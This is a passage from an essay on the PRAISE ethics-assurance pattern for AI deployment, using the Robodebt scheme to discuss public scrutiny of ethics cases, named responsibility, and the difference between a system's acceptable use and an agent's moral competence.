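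An office should also have to explain publicly why it considers an objection unreasonable, and let someone else review that judgement. In Robodebt, the tribunal repeatedly found that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court to settle the question.

### A finished case as cover

PRAISE would probably have stopped Robodebt if the department had applied it honestly. People who owed nothing risked being given a false debt and got little or nothing in return, a combination that the justice branch rules out. But a department can write a false or superficial case and then use it to deflect criticism. Officials told Cabinet that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income, and they left out the earlier warning that it would need new legislation. They could have put the same false statement in the non-maleficence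 branch.

Porter and colleagues warn against treating the pattern as a checklist, but a warning won't stop someone who wants to mislead. A stronger reply is that a written argument leaves a record that others can check. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and approved a settlement of A$112 million. The inquiry later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. A new claim based on them alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The new claim never went to trial, but the documents made a clear difference. An ethics case can protect people in the same way only if those outside the office can read it and its evidence, preferably before the harm occurs.

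### Who is responsible

A completed case may also encourage people to treat a document as responsible for a decision. A manager might say that the office followed the pattern, while a clinician or caseworker takes the blame for the result. Porter and colleagues deliberately leave responsibility out of PRAISE and suggest a separate argument for it.

Requiring a named person to accept the case and its remaining risks would help, as in safety engineering. But that person also has to question what they sign. The inquiry found that the minister who took Robodebt to Cabinet knew about the earlier legal warning and failed to ask why it had disappeared from the proposal. As minister, he was responsible for the proposal, but that did not protect the people who later received false debts.

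### Acceptable use and an ethical agent

The top claim in a PRAISE case is about people's decision to use a system in a particular way, so even a convincing case wouldn't show that the system itself is ethical. Robodebt's formula had no moral qualities, and how acceptable it was depended on its use. LSJ cites the inquiry's finding that before Robodebt, the government had averaged incomes relatively rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt did far more harm with the same calculation by applying it on a huge scale to people who hadn't agreed to it.

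Conversely, an agent with excellent moral judgement could be part of an unacceptable system. The benefits office might deploy an agent that understands hardship and makes few mistakes, but abolish appeals, leaving the few people it wrongs with no remedy. Evidence that the agent is morally competent would not make that arrangement fair.

Kaas and colleagues hold that AI systems lack humans' normative commitments and capacity for considered judgement, so people must consider the consequences of deploying them. Some philosophers might dispute this description of AI, but the office can argue that its use of the agent is acceptable without settling the dispute. For this argument, it needs evidence about the agent's errors, the appeals process, who bears the risks and whether they can object.

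As an agent gains discretion, it becomes harder to separate the claim that its use is acceptable from the claim that it is morally competent. If the benefits agent chooses among three actions under published rules, the office can specify most of what acceptable conduct requires. If the agent may also waive a debt on compassionate grounds or decide that a rule shouldn't apply, whether its use is acceptable depends much more on how good its judgement is. The office would then need to include evidence of moral competence in its case for acceptable use, or leave those decisions to a person.
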